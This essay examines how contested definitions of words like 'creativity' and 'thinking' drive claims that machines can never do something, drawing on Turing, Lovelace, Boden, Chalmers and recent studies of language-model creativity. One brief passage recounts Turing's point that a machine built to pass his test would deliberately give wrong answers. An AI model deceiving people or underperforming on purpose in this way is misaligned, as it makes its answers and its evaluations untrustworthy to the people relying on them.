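# How contested definitions drive arguments that machines can never do something

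## How a definition can decide what a machine can do

An impossibility argument about machines is an argument that no machine, or no machine of some stated kind, can ever have a certain ability or quality, such as creativity, reason, understanding, or the ability to tell right from wrong. People have made such arguments since the 1840s, when Ada Lovelace wrote that Charles Babbage's planned calculating engine had no pretensions to originate anything, and they now make them about artificial intelligence (AI). Some of these arguments are about what machines will fail to do, and others are about what a word means. Many mix the two, as when someone defines "think" so that nothing mechanical could qualify and then predicts that computers will never manage certain tasks. Enthusiasts make the same mistake in reverse when they conclude from a good test score that a machine has a mind.

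### Turing's list

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing described a kind of critic who grants everything machines have done so far but claims that no machine will ever do X. The examples he collected include being kind, having a sense of humour, telling right from wrong, using words properly, learning from experience, doing something really new, falling in love, and enjoying strawberries and cream.

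People usually gave no support for these claims, and Turing thought they were generalising from the machines they had seen. A person sees thousands of machines in a lifetime, all ugly, built for a narrow purpose and limited in behaviour, and concludes that machines must be like that. Turing compared this to English children who decide, from a sample that is too small and too local, that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. Many of the limits people had noticed came from the tiny storage capacity of the machines around them. Turing thought the complaint that a machine cannot behave in many different ways was just a complaint that it cannot store much, and until shortly before 1950 a store of even a thousand digits was rare.

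That diagnosis fits critics who would change their minds if they saw a better machine. Turing noticed that others are unimpressed even when they are told that a machine can do one of the things on the list and told what method it would use, because the method, being mechanical, strikes them as "really rather base". Every machine has a mechanical method, so if having one is enough to disqualify the result, no machine will ever do X. The critic's claim then can't be refuted, because it no longer predicts anything about future machines.

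### "Machines cannot make mistakes"

The list of things machines supposedly cannot do includes making mistakes. This is an odd criticism of a machine, and Turing's reply is a small example of how to rebut an impossibility argument.

Turing first looked for a testable version of the claim that machines cannot make mistakes. Perhaps the critic means that an interrogator, questioning a person and a machine from another room, could identify the machine by setting arithmetic problems, because it would never get one wrong. Turing replied that a machine built to pass for a person would deliberately give some wrong answers.

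Turing suspected that the claim "machines never make mistakes" drew its appeal from a confusion between two kinds of mistake. One kind, an error of functioning, happens when a mechanical or electrical fault makes a machine behave differently from how its designers intended. Philosophers like to ignore such faults and discuss "abstract machines", which are mathematical fictions. By definition, an abstract machine cannot suffer an error of functioning, so in this sense the claim is true of all abstract machines.

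An error of conclusion can arise only once somebody attaches a meaning to the machine's output, for instance by reading it as equations or English sentences. The machine makes such an error when its output, read that way, is false. A machine in perfect working order can do this. It might type "0 = 1" repeatedly, or it might draw general conclusions from limited evidence, as scientists do, a method that must sometimes give false results.

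So the critic's premise is true by definition in one sense of "mistake", but the conclusion uses the word in another sense, which makes it false. Changing a word's meaning between premise and conclusion is called equivocation. It is hard to spot because the premise and the conclusion each sound right when read alone.

### Why Turing changed the question

Turing did not want to start with the question "Can machines think?" Answering it would require definitions of "machine" and "think", and if those came from ordinary usage, an opinion poll would settle the question, which he thought absurd. He proposed a game instead. At first, a man and a woman sit out of sight while an interrogator puts typed questions to both and tries to tell which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help. Then a machine takes the man's part. Turing replaced the original question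 with whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before.

This imitation game is an operational test, meaning a stated procedure whose result decides whether a system counts as having some ability. Turing believed that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about a billion binary digits would play the game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. He also predicted that by the end of the century, people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. Either prediction could come true without the other, because how people use the word "thinking" need not depend on how well machines play the game.

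The substitution assumes that physical and intellectual abilities can be separated, since typed questions hide the body, and Turing counted this as an advantage. It also assumes that conversation tests enough of the intellect, because an interrogator can bring up almost any subject. In Turing's example dialogue, the hidden player declines to write a sonnet, solves a small chess problem, and adds 34,957 to 70,764, answering 105,621 after a pause of about thirty seconds. The correct sum is 105,721, but Turing does not comment on the error.

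The imitation game is also lopsided, because success counts for much more than failure. A machine might lose because it thinks differently from a person, just as a person pretending to be a computer would be given away by slow arithmetic. Turing admitted that this was a strong objection, and answered only that it need not trouble anyone if a machine does succeed.

The largest assumption is that a player's answers are enough evidence of thought. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had denied this in a 1949 lecture, demanding that a machine write a sonnet because of emotions it had felt, and know that it had written it. Turing replied that if only feeling oneself think can prove thought, then nobody has proof that anyone else thinks either, and people get by on the "polite convention" that everyone does. He added that examiners already use unexpected questions in oral examinations to tell whether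 a candidate understands a subject or has learnt it "parrot fashion". Turing imagined a machine defending its sonnet by explaining why "a winter's day" would scan in place of "a summer's day" and still be wrong, and doubted that Jefferson would call answers of that quality an easy contrivance. He accepted that consciousness remained mysterious, but claimed that the question about the game could be answered without solving that mystery.

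Turing hoped to produce a good player by teaching. He had built a simple "child machine" in which a reward signal made it more likely to repeat what it had just done and a punishment signal made it less likely. He noted that these definitions of reward and punishment don't presuppose any feelings in the machine. Reinforcement learning, a standard way of training AI systems today, works on the same principle. A program tries things, receives a numerical score, and changes so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. Current arguments are mostly about language models, which are programs that developers train to predict the next token, a piece of text that is typically a word or part of a word. Developers often train them further, partly by reinforcement learning, to follow instructions and solve problems. An AI agent is a system, now usually built around a language model, that takes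 many steps towards a goal, for example by running programs or searching the web.

### Three ways to define one ability

Suppose the ability in question is tasting whether a soup has enough salt.

A performance definition covers only what somebody does or produces. On this definition, a person can taste soup for salt if they correctly judge the saltiness of bowl after bowl. Twenty bowls with known amounts of salt would make a fair test.

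A process definition also requires that the verdict come by way of the tongue. A cook who read the recipe and did the arithmetic might give the same twenty verdicts but would not meet the definition.

An inner-state definition requires experience, feeling or intrinsic meaning, which behaviour alone cannot establish. Here the soup must taste salty *to* somebody.

A kitchen salt meter measures how well soup conducts electricity. If tasting is defined by performance, the meter can taste soup. If it is defined by process, the answer depends on which process the definition requires, because the meter responds to the salt in the bowl but has no taste buds. If it is defined by inner state, nearly everyone would say the meter cannot taste, and another thousand correct readings would not change their minds. For the same meter, then, the claim "a machine cannot taste soup" is false under the first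 definition, unsettled under the second and very probably true under the third.

When a word has two meanings, it is easy to equivocate. For example, someone might argue that no machine can taste, that seasoning a soup properly takes someone who can taste, and that kitchens will therefore always need a person to check the salt. The first premise is plausible only if tasting means having an experience, and the second only if it means judging the seasoning correctly. The conclusion is false because a cheap meter can check the salt.

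Process definitions are easier to test than they look. The same twenty bowls cannot distinguish the taster from the recipe-reader, but a secretly over-salted bowl can. In Turing's oral examination, the examiner likewise changes the conditions until a shortcut would fail. If a process does not affect behaviour under any conditions, an observer has to look inside the system, which is laborious but often possible with a computer program. An inner-state definition cannot be tested in either of these ways without a theory of which physical arrangements go with which experiences.

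Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, divides views of "understanding" in much the same way. Behaviourist views go by observable competence, functionalist and representational views go by how internal states are organised, and grounding-based views require internal representations to get their meaning through suitable links to perception and action. The behaviourist views are performance definitions, and the functionalist ones are process definitions. Grounding-based views fall awkwardly between process and inner-state definitions, because an engineer can install and check a link to a camera but may not be able to install or check the meaning that the link is supposed to confer.

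### When a dispute is about the word

A verbal dispute is a disagreement that disappears once the parties stop using one word in different senses. The standard example comes from the American philosopher William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the trunk is always between them. Everybody agrees about where the man and the squirrel are at each moment, but they disagree about whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if "going round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of it, but not if it means being in front of it, then at its side, then behind it.

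In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), the philosopher David Chalmers gives a procedure for testing whether a dispute is verbal, meaning that it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what some term means. The parties stop using the term and look for a sentence without it that they still disagree about, where that disagreement is part of the original one. If there is such a sentence, and their disagreement over it is not itself verbal, the original dispute had substance. If there is no such sentence, the dispute was very probably verbal.

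People who disagree about whether O.J. Simpson is a murderer can stop using the word "murderer" and still disagree about whether he used a knife, but people who disagree about whether Pluto is a planet may have nothing left to argue about once they stop using the word "planet". For questions of the form "What is X?", Chalmers suggests numbering the senses of X. If one side says freedom is the ability to do what one wants and the other says it is the ability to be the ultimate source of one's choices, these become freedom-1 and freedom-2, and the two sides can check whether they still disagree. They might, for example, disagree about which of the two moral responsibility requires.

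Whether a dispute is only about words depends on the people having it as well as on the sentence they disagree about. Two cooks who accept all of a salt meter's readings but argue over whether it "tastes" are wasting their time. But if one of them expects the meter to give wrong readings for creamy soups, they disagree about something they can test.

Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, applies the numbering idea to "intelligence". Researchers who studied the language model GPT-4 judged that it could reasonably count as an early, incomplete artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI scientist, said that current systems are not as smart as a household cat. Nguyen argues that such verdicts concern different facets of intelligence, including performance, reasoning and efficiency, and that giving each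 facet its own name would make the conflicts easier to untangle. That seems right, but separate names would not settle the whole disagreement. Part of LeCun's complaint was that the systems plan poorly, which is a claim about performance that can be stated without the word "intelligence" and tested. Chalmers calls this kind of disagreement a partly verbal dispute, and many arguments about AI are of this kind.

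The procedure is known to fail when a language has no other words for what is in dispute. If "good" were the only moral term in English, barring it would leave people unable to state a real moral disagreement. Chalmers thinks such cases are rare and involve especially basic concepts. Experience is plausibly one of these concepts. Anyone asked to say what a salt meter lacks, without using "feel", "experience", "conscious" or a synonym, will soon be stuck, but that doesn't show there was nothing to say. So when a definition refers to an inner state, failing to restate a disagreement without the barred word is weaker evidence that the disagreement is merely verbal.

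### Why people go on fighting over the word

Cohnitz observes in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements* (2020) that the right response to a merely verbal dispute would seem to be to declare it over. Disputes about machine thought have gone on since well before Turing, partly because "intelligent" and "creative" are compliments.

The American philosopher Charles Stevenson, in *Persuasive Definitions* (1938; Polish edition, *Definicje perswazyjne*), defined a persuasive definition as one that gives a familiar word a new descriptive meaning while leaving its emotional charge largely intact. People use such definitions, knowingly or not, to redirect approval, and Stevenson called the words "prizes". In an example retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson*, one speaker says that a friend with little schooling and poor grammar lacks culture. Another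 replies that "culture" in its true sense means imaginative sensitivity and originality, which the friend has in abundance. Neither speaker has learnt anything new about the friend, but the second wants the admiration attached to the word to go to imagination and originality instead of schooling and grammar.

According to Stevenson, the word "real" or "true" before a contested noun is a sign of a persuasive definition. Arguments about AI often refer to real understanding, true creativity and genuine intelligence. A sceptic who grants that a program wrote a good poem but denies that this was true creativity may be withholding the praise that the word "creativity" carries. A company that quietly narrows what "AGI" covers and then applies the term to its product is claiming the term's prestige for itself.

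This does not make the redefinition wrong. Stevenson thought this sort of persuasion was sometimes legitimate, even necessary, and Aberdein's *Persuasive Definition* (1997) proposes a condition for when it is. The person redefining the word must make plain which theory the new sense comes from and justify the change, so that the listener can recognise the redefinition. Aberdein compares this to changes of meaning in science. The followers of Copernicus defined "planet" in a way their opponents would not have accepted, but they could answer the charge of changing the subject by pointing at the planets. Understanding and creativity are harder to point at, so anyone redefining them has more to explain. A definition of creativity published before a program met the old one also deserves more trust than one published the week after. Observers of the field use the term "AI effect" for the tendency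 to stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once machines can do it.

In *Essentially Contested Concepts*, the British philosopher W. B. Gallie (1956) held that using some concepts, such as art and democracy, inevitably involves endless dispute about their proper use, and that good arguments and evidence can sustain the dispute but never end it. He imagined a championship in a game like skittles, with no points or judges, where the title belongs to whichever team plays best. One team cultivates speed, another direction, and others height or spin. Each has supporters who sincerely believe their team are the true champions, and no general principle can rank a superb display of speed against a superb display of direction.

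People use what Gallie called an essentially contested concept to praise a complex achievement, whose parts they can reasonably rank in different orders. The concept is also "open", meaning that nobody can predict how new circumstances will change what counts as achieving it. Each side knows that others contest its use of the word, and uses the word against them. To separate these concepts from confusions in which people are just talking about different things, Gallie added that all sides must look back to a shared exemplar, and that their rivalry must plausibly help to sustain or improve the achievement.

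Creativity and intelligence fit most of Gallie's account fairly well, with admired human work as the exemplar, though Gallie did not discuss machines. If they do fit, a critic who revises the standard for creativity after seeing what a program can produce may be acting in good faith, since open concepts change in that way. But a critic who is free to revise the standard cannot also predict that machines will *never* meet it, because that prediction needs a standard that can be stated in advance. Enthusiasts who announce without qualification that machines have now achieved creativity face the same problem.

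### Four questions

An impossibility argument that is meant to bear on the future should survive four questions.

1. Which definition of the disputed word does it use: performance, process or inner state?
2. What failure should an observer see if the argument is sound?
3. Did that failure appear, and did it last?
4. What would the person making the argument accept as a refutation?

The claim "Machines cannot make mistakes" shows how much depends on the answer to the first question. If "mistake" means an error of functioning in an abstract machine, there is no failure to observe, so the third question doesn't apply and the claim is useless as a forecast. If it means an error of conclusion, the claim implies that no working computer will ever print a false sentence, which language models have already done.

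The third question has two parts because a failure can be real when somebody reports it and gone a few years later. A critic who said in 1950 that computers could not store much was right about the computers that existed then. An impossibility argument works only if the failure persists through changes in storage, speed and method. If machines have been getting better at the task, one remaining example of failure is weak evidence that the failure will persist.

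The fourth question is the one that people making these arguments least often answer. Turing tried to answer it for his opponents. He expected most of those who argued from mathematical logic to accept the imitation game as a basis for discussion. He thought that those who attributed thought to an immortal soul, or who found thinking machines too dreadful to contemplate, would probably not be interested in any criteria. He believed Jefferson could be persuaded, but this was a guess, because Jefferson demanded emotions actually felt without specifying any sonnet, or conversation about a sonnet, that would meet the demand.

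## Creativity: from Lovelace's "originate" to a calculated ceiling

Lovelace made her remark in 1843, in the notes to her translation of an article about the Analytical Engine, which Babbage designed but never finished. She wanted to prevent exaggerated ideas of its powers. She wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate any thing" and could do whatever people know how to order it to perform. In her view, it could follow mathematical analysis but could not anticipate new relations or truths.

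In another note, Lovelace suggested that the Engine might compose elaborate music of any length or complexity if people could express the relations between musical sounds in the right form. Such music would be new, so by "originate" she must have meant more than producing something new. She probably meant that whatever the Engine produced would have its origin in the orders somebody had put in. This is a process definition, under which one of two identical pieces of music could be original because a composer thought of it, while the other was not because it followed from instructions.

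Lovelace's remark about anticipating truths is easier to test. If it applied to all machines, a machine would refute it by finding a relation nobody knew. *On the Creativity of AI Agents* (Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) describes a case from theoretical physics in which the language model GPT-5.2 simplified a set of expressions, found a pattern in them and proposed a general formula. Another version of the model reached the same formula and proved it. But Lovelace was describing a single machine, and later readers turned her remark into an argument about what no machine can do.

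### Turing on novelty and surprise

Turing thought Lovelace had no evidence that machines could learn, and he considered two stronger versions of her objection. One was that a machine can never do anything really new. He answered with the proverb that there is nothing new under the sun, and argued that nobody can be certain their own original work did not grow from teaching or from following well-known general principles. If a machine's work is not original because it can be traced to earlier instruction, then much human work is not original either.

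Turing thought Lovelace's objection was better stated as the claim that a machine can never take us by surprise. Anybody can test that claim, and Turing reported that machines often surprised him, usually because he had calculated in a hurry and guessed wrong about what they would do. He expected critics to reply that the surprise came from a creative act in his own mind and was no credit to the machine. He answered that being surprised by a person or a book requires the same creative act.

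Turing traced the objection to an assumption that philosophers and mathematicians are prone to make, that a mind presented with a fact sees all its consequences at once. A programmer can know every instruction in a program and still have no idea what will follow from them. So "a computer does only what we tell it to do" is true if it means that the program and its inputs determine the output, leaving aside faults and random numbers, but false if it means that the programmer had the output in mind. Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, reported in 1959 that a computer could learn to play draughts better than the person who wrote its program.

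Turing also noted that a learning machine's teacher would often be largely ignorant of what was going on inside it. Developers of language models are in this position. They choose the data and training method, then test the model to find out what it can do.

### New to whom?

The British philosopher and cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, whose book *The Creative Mind* first appeared in 1990, held that an idea or a piece of work is creative if it is new, surprising and valuable. Surprise alone is too weak a standard, since a broken printer can be surprising. Boden also distinguished ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that nobody in history has had before. A child who works out unaided that adding up the odd numbers from 1 always gives a square has had an idea of the first kind, and it is just as impressive even though others had it thousands of years ago.

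Boden also described three kinds of creativity, according to how an idea surprises. Combinational creativity puts familiar ideas together in an unfamiliar way, as a poetic image does. Exploratory creativity works within a conceptual space, her term for the system of rules and habits that fixes what is possible in a domain, as when a composer writes a new fugue. Transformational creativity changes the space, so that people can think things they could not have thought before. Geometers did this when they dropped Euclid's assumption about parallel lines.

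All of these criteria can be judged from the product and its history, so this is a performance definition, though people can still argue about what counts as "valuable". Boden treated whether a computer could *really* be creative, as opposed to producing work that appears creative, as a separate question. She thought science could not settle it, because answering it is partly a moral decision about what standing to give the machine.

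### The Lovelace Test

Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci wanted something stricter than Turing's surprise, which a lazy programmer can have every day. In *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test* (2001) they proposed that an artificial agent passes if it meets these conditions:

1. It produces some output.
2. The output comes from processes the agent can repeat, and isn't the result of a fluke hardware error.
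3. The agent's designer, or somebody with the designer's knowledge and resources, cannot explain how the agent produced it.

Bringsjord and Ferrucci had built Brutus, a program that wrote short stories about betrayal. They could explain its stories from the knowledge and story structures they had given it, so Brutus failed the test. That verdict seems right. Under the third condition, a hand-written program gets no credit for anything its designers put in, which is what Lovelace would have wanted.

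The Lovelace Test, which a program passes only if its developers cannot explain how it produced its output, is hard to apply to trained networks because it depends on what counts as an explanation. If a complete record of the arithmetic counts, no computer program will ever pass. Developers can explain everything a language model does, because they can rerun the same calculation and get the same words. If an explanation has to be something a person can follow, such as why the model chose one word over another, developers cannot give one for most outputs. A language model then passes when it completes "the cat sat on the" with "mat", because none of the test's three conditions requires the output to be new or good.

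A network that nobody can fully explain passes the Lovelace Test too easily, unless the standard for "explain" is so low that nothing can pass. The test also makes creativity depend on what researchers know. Holyoak (2026), a cognitive scientist and poet who compared how he wrote one short poem with how GPT-5 works, mentions recent work identifying some of the internal mechanisms that let language models produce metre and rhyme. As that work advances, a poem that passed the test could start to fail it without a word of the poem changing, which would make the AI effect part of the definition of creativity. Yet few people would say that a poet stops being creative when a neuroscientist explains how she writes.

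### Cropley's ceiling

David Cropley, a professor of engineering innovation at the University of South Australia, went back to the product and calculated a limit. His 2025 paper in the *Journal of Creative Behaviour* has the title *"The Cat Sat on the …?" Why Generative AI Has Limited Creativity*. The reasoning, as Dolan (2025), in *A mathematical ceiling limits generative AI to amateur-level creativity*, sets it out, starts from the standard definition in psychology, on which a creative product is both effective (useful, or fit for its purpose) and original. Cropley multiplied the two:

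creativity = effectiveness × novelty, or C = E × N

Next comes a claim about language models. To be effective, a model must choose words that are likely to fit. "Mat" fits very well after "the cat sat on the", but everybody expects it, so it is not novel. "Red wrench" would be novel and make no sense. Cropley therefore treated novelty as the inverse of effectiveness, in a linear approximation. With both on a scale from 0 to 1, that means N = 1 − E, and so

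C = E(1 − E) = E − E²

The slope of this curve is 1 − 2E, which is zero when E is 0.5. C reaches its maximum at that point, 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

| Effectiveness (E) | Novelty (1 − E) | Creativity E(1 − E) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |

Cropley compared the 0.25 ceiling with the "Four C" model, a scale of human creativity that runs from personal interpretation (mini-c) through everyday amateur work (little-c) and professional work (Pro-c) to legendary work (Big-C). He put the ceiling at the boundary between little-c and Pro-c.

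The algebra is right, and given the premises no language model can score above 0.25. But 0.25 is a low score only because other creators can do better. The rule N = 1 − E applies to language models but not to people. According to Dolan, Cropley held that people can combine extreme novelty with extreme effectiveness, so a human work might have 0.9 of each and score 0.81.

The same limit seems to apply to human writing, because a language model can assign a probability to any text, including one that a person wrote. If a word's probability measures its effectiveness and its improbability measures its novelty, then every word in *Hamlet* also scores at most 0.25. Shakespeare can score higher only if someone judges novelty and effectiveness in another way, for instance by asking readers or critics, and the same people should then judge the machine's work. "Novel" means *improbable as the next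 word* in the derivation of the limit, but *original in the eyes of experts* in the comparison with human achievement.

### Longer texts and checked answers

The premise also causes problems for any text longer than a word. A language model calculates a text's probability by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, each conditioned on the tokens before it. Suppose a model writes 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9. Each token on its own has a creativity score of 0.09. The probability of the whole text is 0.9 multiplied by itself 100 times, about 0.000027, or one in 38,000. If that is the text's effectiveness, its novelty is 0.99997 and its creativity is about 0.000027.

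Now suppose each of the 100 tokens had a probability of 0.5. Each token would score the maximum of 0.25, but the whole text would have a probability of about 8 × 10⁻³¹, so its creativity would be practically zero and far below that of the more predictable text. The ranking of the two texts therefore reverses depending on whether creativity is calculated for each token or for the whole text.

For a 100-token text as a whole to reach the ceiling, it would need a total probability of 0.5, or about 0.993 for each token. The model would then produce exactly the same text half the time, which nobody would call the peak of creativity. Almost every good paragraph has very unlikely exact wording, and nobody thinks that makes it ineffective. Cropley could avoid this by averaging over tokens, but an average measures how predictable the wording is, so a startling idea in plain words would get a low score.

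The second difficulty comes from answers that somebody can check. Suppose a model gives the correct solution to a hard problem a probability of 0.001. By the formula, the solution's effectiveness is 0.001 and its creativity is just under 0.001. Then an independent checker, such as a program that runs the code or verifies the proof, confirms that the solution works. Its effectiveness, in the ordinary sense of doing what it is for, is now 1. Its novelty is still 0.999, so its creativity is 0.999, about four times the supposed maximum.

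Repeated attempts can find such answers. The chance of getting the solution at least once is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent, with 1,000 independent attempts, and over 99 per cent with 5,000. The checker discards the rest. It is reasonable to say that the language model by itself deserves no credit for effectiveness that comes from the checker, but people also write drafts and discard most of them, and nobody considers a novelist less creative for doing so. Franceschelli and Musolesi note that AI agents already work in a similar loop, evaluating their output and continuing until they judge it good enough.

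Training can also loosen the link between probability and familiarity. When developers use reinforcement learning to reward correct answers, a model learns to give high probability to whatever earned the reward, even if it was uncommon in the text the model first learnt from.

Some of this falls within the paper's stated limits. Dolan reports that the linear rule simplifies more complex ideas from information theory, and that the analysis assumes greedy decoding (always taking the most probable token) or simple sampling. It does not cover every way of prompting a model, or people editing the results. Read with those limits, the paper applies to a model producing text in a single pass, not to a system that makes thousands of attempts and checks them.

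Cropley's public statements went further. In a press release from the University of South Australia (2025), he said that AI's creative capacity "can never reach professional or expert standards under current design principles", and that a language model will always produce something average. He allowed that a new architecture, able to generate ideas not tied to past statistical patterns, might reach expert level. Unlike the formula, which gave 0.25 without anyone rating a poem or a design, this prediction can be tested. It would be refuted if experts who didn't know who made the work repeatedly judged a system's output to be of professional standard, unless Cropley then classified that system as a new design. Without a list of the current design principles, nobody can tell in advance which systems his "never" covers.

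### Doing something creative and being creative

Franceschelli and Musolesi argue more carefully for a limit. They separate functionalist creativity, which depends on a product's observable features, from ontological creativity, which depends on how the product came about and on the person and society behind it. They grant that AI agents have functionalist creativity. Agents produce new, surprising and valuable results, but Franceschelli and Musolesi consider these combinational and exploratory, and think agents cannot currently achieve what Boden calls transformational creativity.

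According to the argument, an agent follows the patterns of its domain and does not break them, because it chooses each action by having a language model predict what is likely to come next. The tools its developers built carry the same assumptions. Some agents can write new tools, but these come from the same language model, which is a probabilistic model of human language and subject to human limits. Agents therefore interpolate between known examples or extrapolate beyond them, but they don't do what Franceschelli and Musolesi call hyperpolation, which means leaving the space of examples by changing or dropping one of the dimensions that define it.

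This argument has two weak points. First, a language model normally gives every possible token some probability, so it could produce any text unless the sampling method excludes unlikely tokens. "Cannot" therefore has to mean "is very unlikely to", and how unlikely is a matter for experiment. Second, being subject to human limits doesn't rule out transformation, since humans invented non-Euclidean geometry.

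Still, the claim is better argued than most of its kind. Franceschelli and Musolesi say what would count against it: agents that invent a new programming paradigm, start an unprecedented artistic style or derive a new non-Euclidean geometry. They also expect that many current constraints could be overcome in the coming years, so they are claiming a limit on present agents, not an impossibility. But they concede that testing for transformational creativity is an open and perhaps unsolvable problem. They class GPT-5.2's physics formula as closer to extrapolation. That may be right, but without an agreed test, a critic could say the same of almost any future discovery once its steps are known.

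As for ontological creativity, Franceschelli and Musolesi find that agents lack intrinsic motivation, an interest in the task for its own sake. Agents also lack continual learning, because what happens in one episode doesn't change the underlying model, and they have no intentions or personality of their own. Franceschelli and Musolesi think a lack of consciousness underlies all of these. As they put it, intelligence may be enough to *do* something creative, but to *be* creative also takes sentience, at least on stricter philosophical definitions.

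So "ontological" covers both process and inner-state definitions. Continual learning is an engineering problem, and anyone with access to a system can check whether its experience changes it. But nothing a system produces can establish that it is conscious. An agent might invent a new geometry and still not be creative on this definition. Using the word this way is fine as long as nobody infers that an agent won't invent one.

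### Counting the distance between words

The largest experiment comparing people with language models tests novelty, which is one part of a performance definition. *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026) used the Divergent Association Task (DAT), in which people name ten nouns as different from each other as possible. A program looks up each word's embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning based on the words that appear near it in ordinary text. It then averages the distances between the first seven valid words and multiplies by 100. Most people score between 50 and 100.

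The researchers had answers from 100,000 people in five English-speaking countries, balanced by age and sex, and collected 500 answers from each model. The main comparison covered GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4-turbo from OpenAI, Claude 3 from Anthropic, Google's GeminiPro and several smaller open models. GPT-4 scored above the human average, and GeminiPro scored about level with it. In a wider set of models released up to June 2025, several more beat the human average, but none beat the average for the top half of the human sample. When the researchers raised GPT-4's temperature, a setting that controls how random its word choices are, it averaged 85.6, higher than 72 per cent of people.

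That is some way above Cropley's average human, though the top human scorers stayed ahead. Huang, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners*, reviewed work up to June 2026 and found the same pattern in most independent comparisons. An older result is harder to reconcile with the formula. Chen and Ding (2023), in *Probing the "Creativity" of Large Language Models*, ran GPT-4 with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, and it outscored 96 per cent of people on the DAT. The test asks for unrelated words, and a list of them is the most probable continuation of that request.

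It is doubtful that any of these scores measure creativity in a machine. Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle (2026), in *Beyond Divergent Creativity*, drew nouns at random from a dictionary database, scored them with a newer kind of embedding that rare words distort less, and found that no family of models beat the random lists. Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues (2026), in *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?*, wrote a simple program that picks words that are far apart. It scored 94.1, against averages of 78.4 for people and 81.1 for language models. Without a check on whether the words suit a purpose, random words score as well as imaginative ones.

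Nakajima and colleagues tried to fix this by adding a cue word, such as "unity". All ten nouns had to relate to the cue while still differing from one another. Smaller model families often did best on this version, while more advanced ones tended to pick words that suited the cue but were less varied. Zhuo, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity*, tested 35 models with 14 million to 2.4 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Larger models scored higher on the ordinary DAT, but the gains shrank with size, and the same happened when the models wrote film plots. The shrinking gains could reflect a real ceiling, as a sceptic might argue, or equally a limit of the test, because ten common nouns can only be so far apart.

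Writing is closer to what people mean by creativity, and the older models did worse at it. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues compared haiku and film synopses by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the open model Vicuna with human examples, and found that the human texts ranged more widely in meaning. They also cite a study in which language models' stories passed a test of creative writing three to ten times less often than professionals' stories. For models of that generation, Cropley's view of the gap between machines and experts looks right, whether or not the formula is sound.

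### The same good idea again

A person takes the DAT once, but millions of people may give the same request to one model. GPT-4-turbo used the word "ocean" in more than 90 per cent of its lists, while the most common word among the 100,000 people, "car", appeared in 1.4 per cent of theirs. Schapiro and colleagues found that the top scorer in their own study, GPT-5.4, put "quasar" in 39 of its 40 lists, although each list was fine on its own. None of the tests they examined, including the DAT, significantly predicted whether a model would give varied answers when asked repeatedly, so a good single answer isn't evidence of variety.

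Sameness also affects the people who work with a model. Clin Lai, Roger Beaty and colleagues at Penn State compared 68 pairs of people with 72 pairs of a person and GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. The pairs took turns thinking of unusual uses for everyday objects and writing short stories. Beaty told McAuliffe (2026), in *Q&A*, that the human pairs produced about 10 uses per object and the human-AI pairs about 12. GPT-4o used about 13 words per idea, while people used three. The human-AI pairs looked more original at first, but the advantage disappeared once the researchers allowed for length.

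The human pairs' ideas were also more varied, and increasingly so as they went on. The preprint, *Creative or Uncreative Partner*, adds that working with GPT-4o negatively affected people's own responses. Lai suspects that they were less engaged. The experiment tests how well a partnership performs, so it bears more on how people should use such a model than on whether a machine can be creative. Nor can results from a single 2024 model show that machines can never be creative. The experiment does show how a scoring method can make responses seem creative, in this case by giving credit for long answers.

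### Asking scientists, and running the experiment

Word lists leave out value, which is half of the definition, and one way to measure it is to ask experts. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, took research puzzles from recent papers in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, removed the authors' hypotheses, and had 26 language models propose new ones. Nineteen were ordinary chat models and seven were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The papers' authors then each rated five AI hypotheses on novelty, feasibility, probability of being true, and their own willingness to pursue them. Of the 6,749 scientists who took part, 5,259 gave usable ratings.

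The chat models' hypotheses tended to resemble one another, while the reasoning models' hypotheses were as diverse as the human authors'. Every model was much less likely than people to propose that an expected effect is absent. People rarely propose such hypotheses either (0.8 per cent of papers), but in nine out of ten cases where they had, no model did. This is a definite gap that future models could close.

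The study cannot show whether AI hypotheses are better or worse than human ones, because the scientists knew that AI had written the hypotheses they rated, and they rated no human hypotheses for comparison. When Bao and colleagues had language models judge novelty, the models scored AI hypotheses clearly higher than the authors' own (one model gave 7.30 against 6.20 on a nine-point scale). Nothing in the experts' ratings supported this difference.

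The ratings bear on Cropley's premise because scientists found a hypothesis more probable and feasible, but less novel, the closer it came to their own. Novelty and apparent promise therefore conflict, but only slightly. Bao and colleagues trained a model on the ratings that picked the more novel of two hypotheses about two-thirds of the time. If novelty were simply one minus feasibility, a model trained on novelty alone would pick the more *feasible* hypothesis only about a third of the time. The novelty-trained versions did so 41 to 49 per cent of the time, which is not far from chance.

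Expert opinion can also be wrong about which ideas will work. *ResearchStudio-Idea* (2026) summarises a blind study in which more than 100 researchers in language processing rated AI ideas as more novel but less feasible than those of human experts. When the researchers carried out the ideas in a follow-up, the AI ideas scored significantly lower than the human ones.

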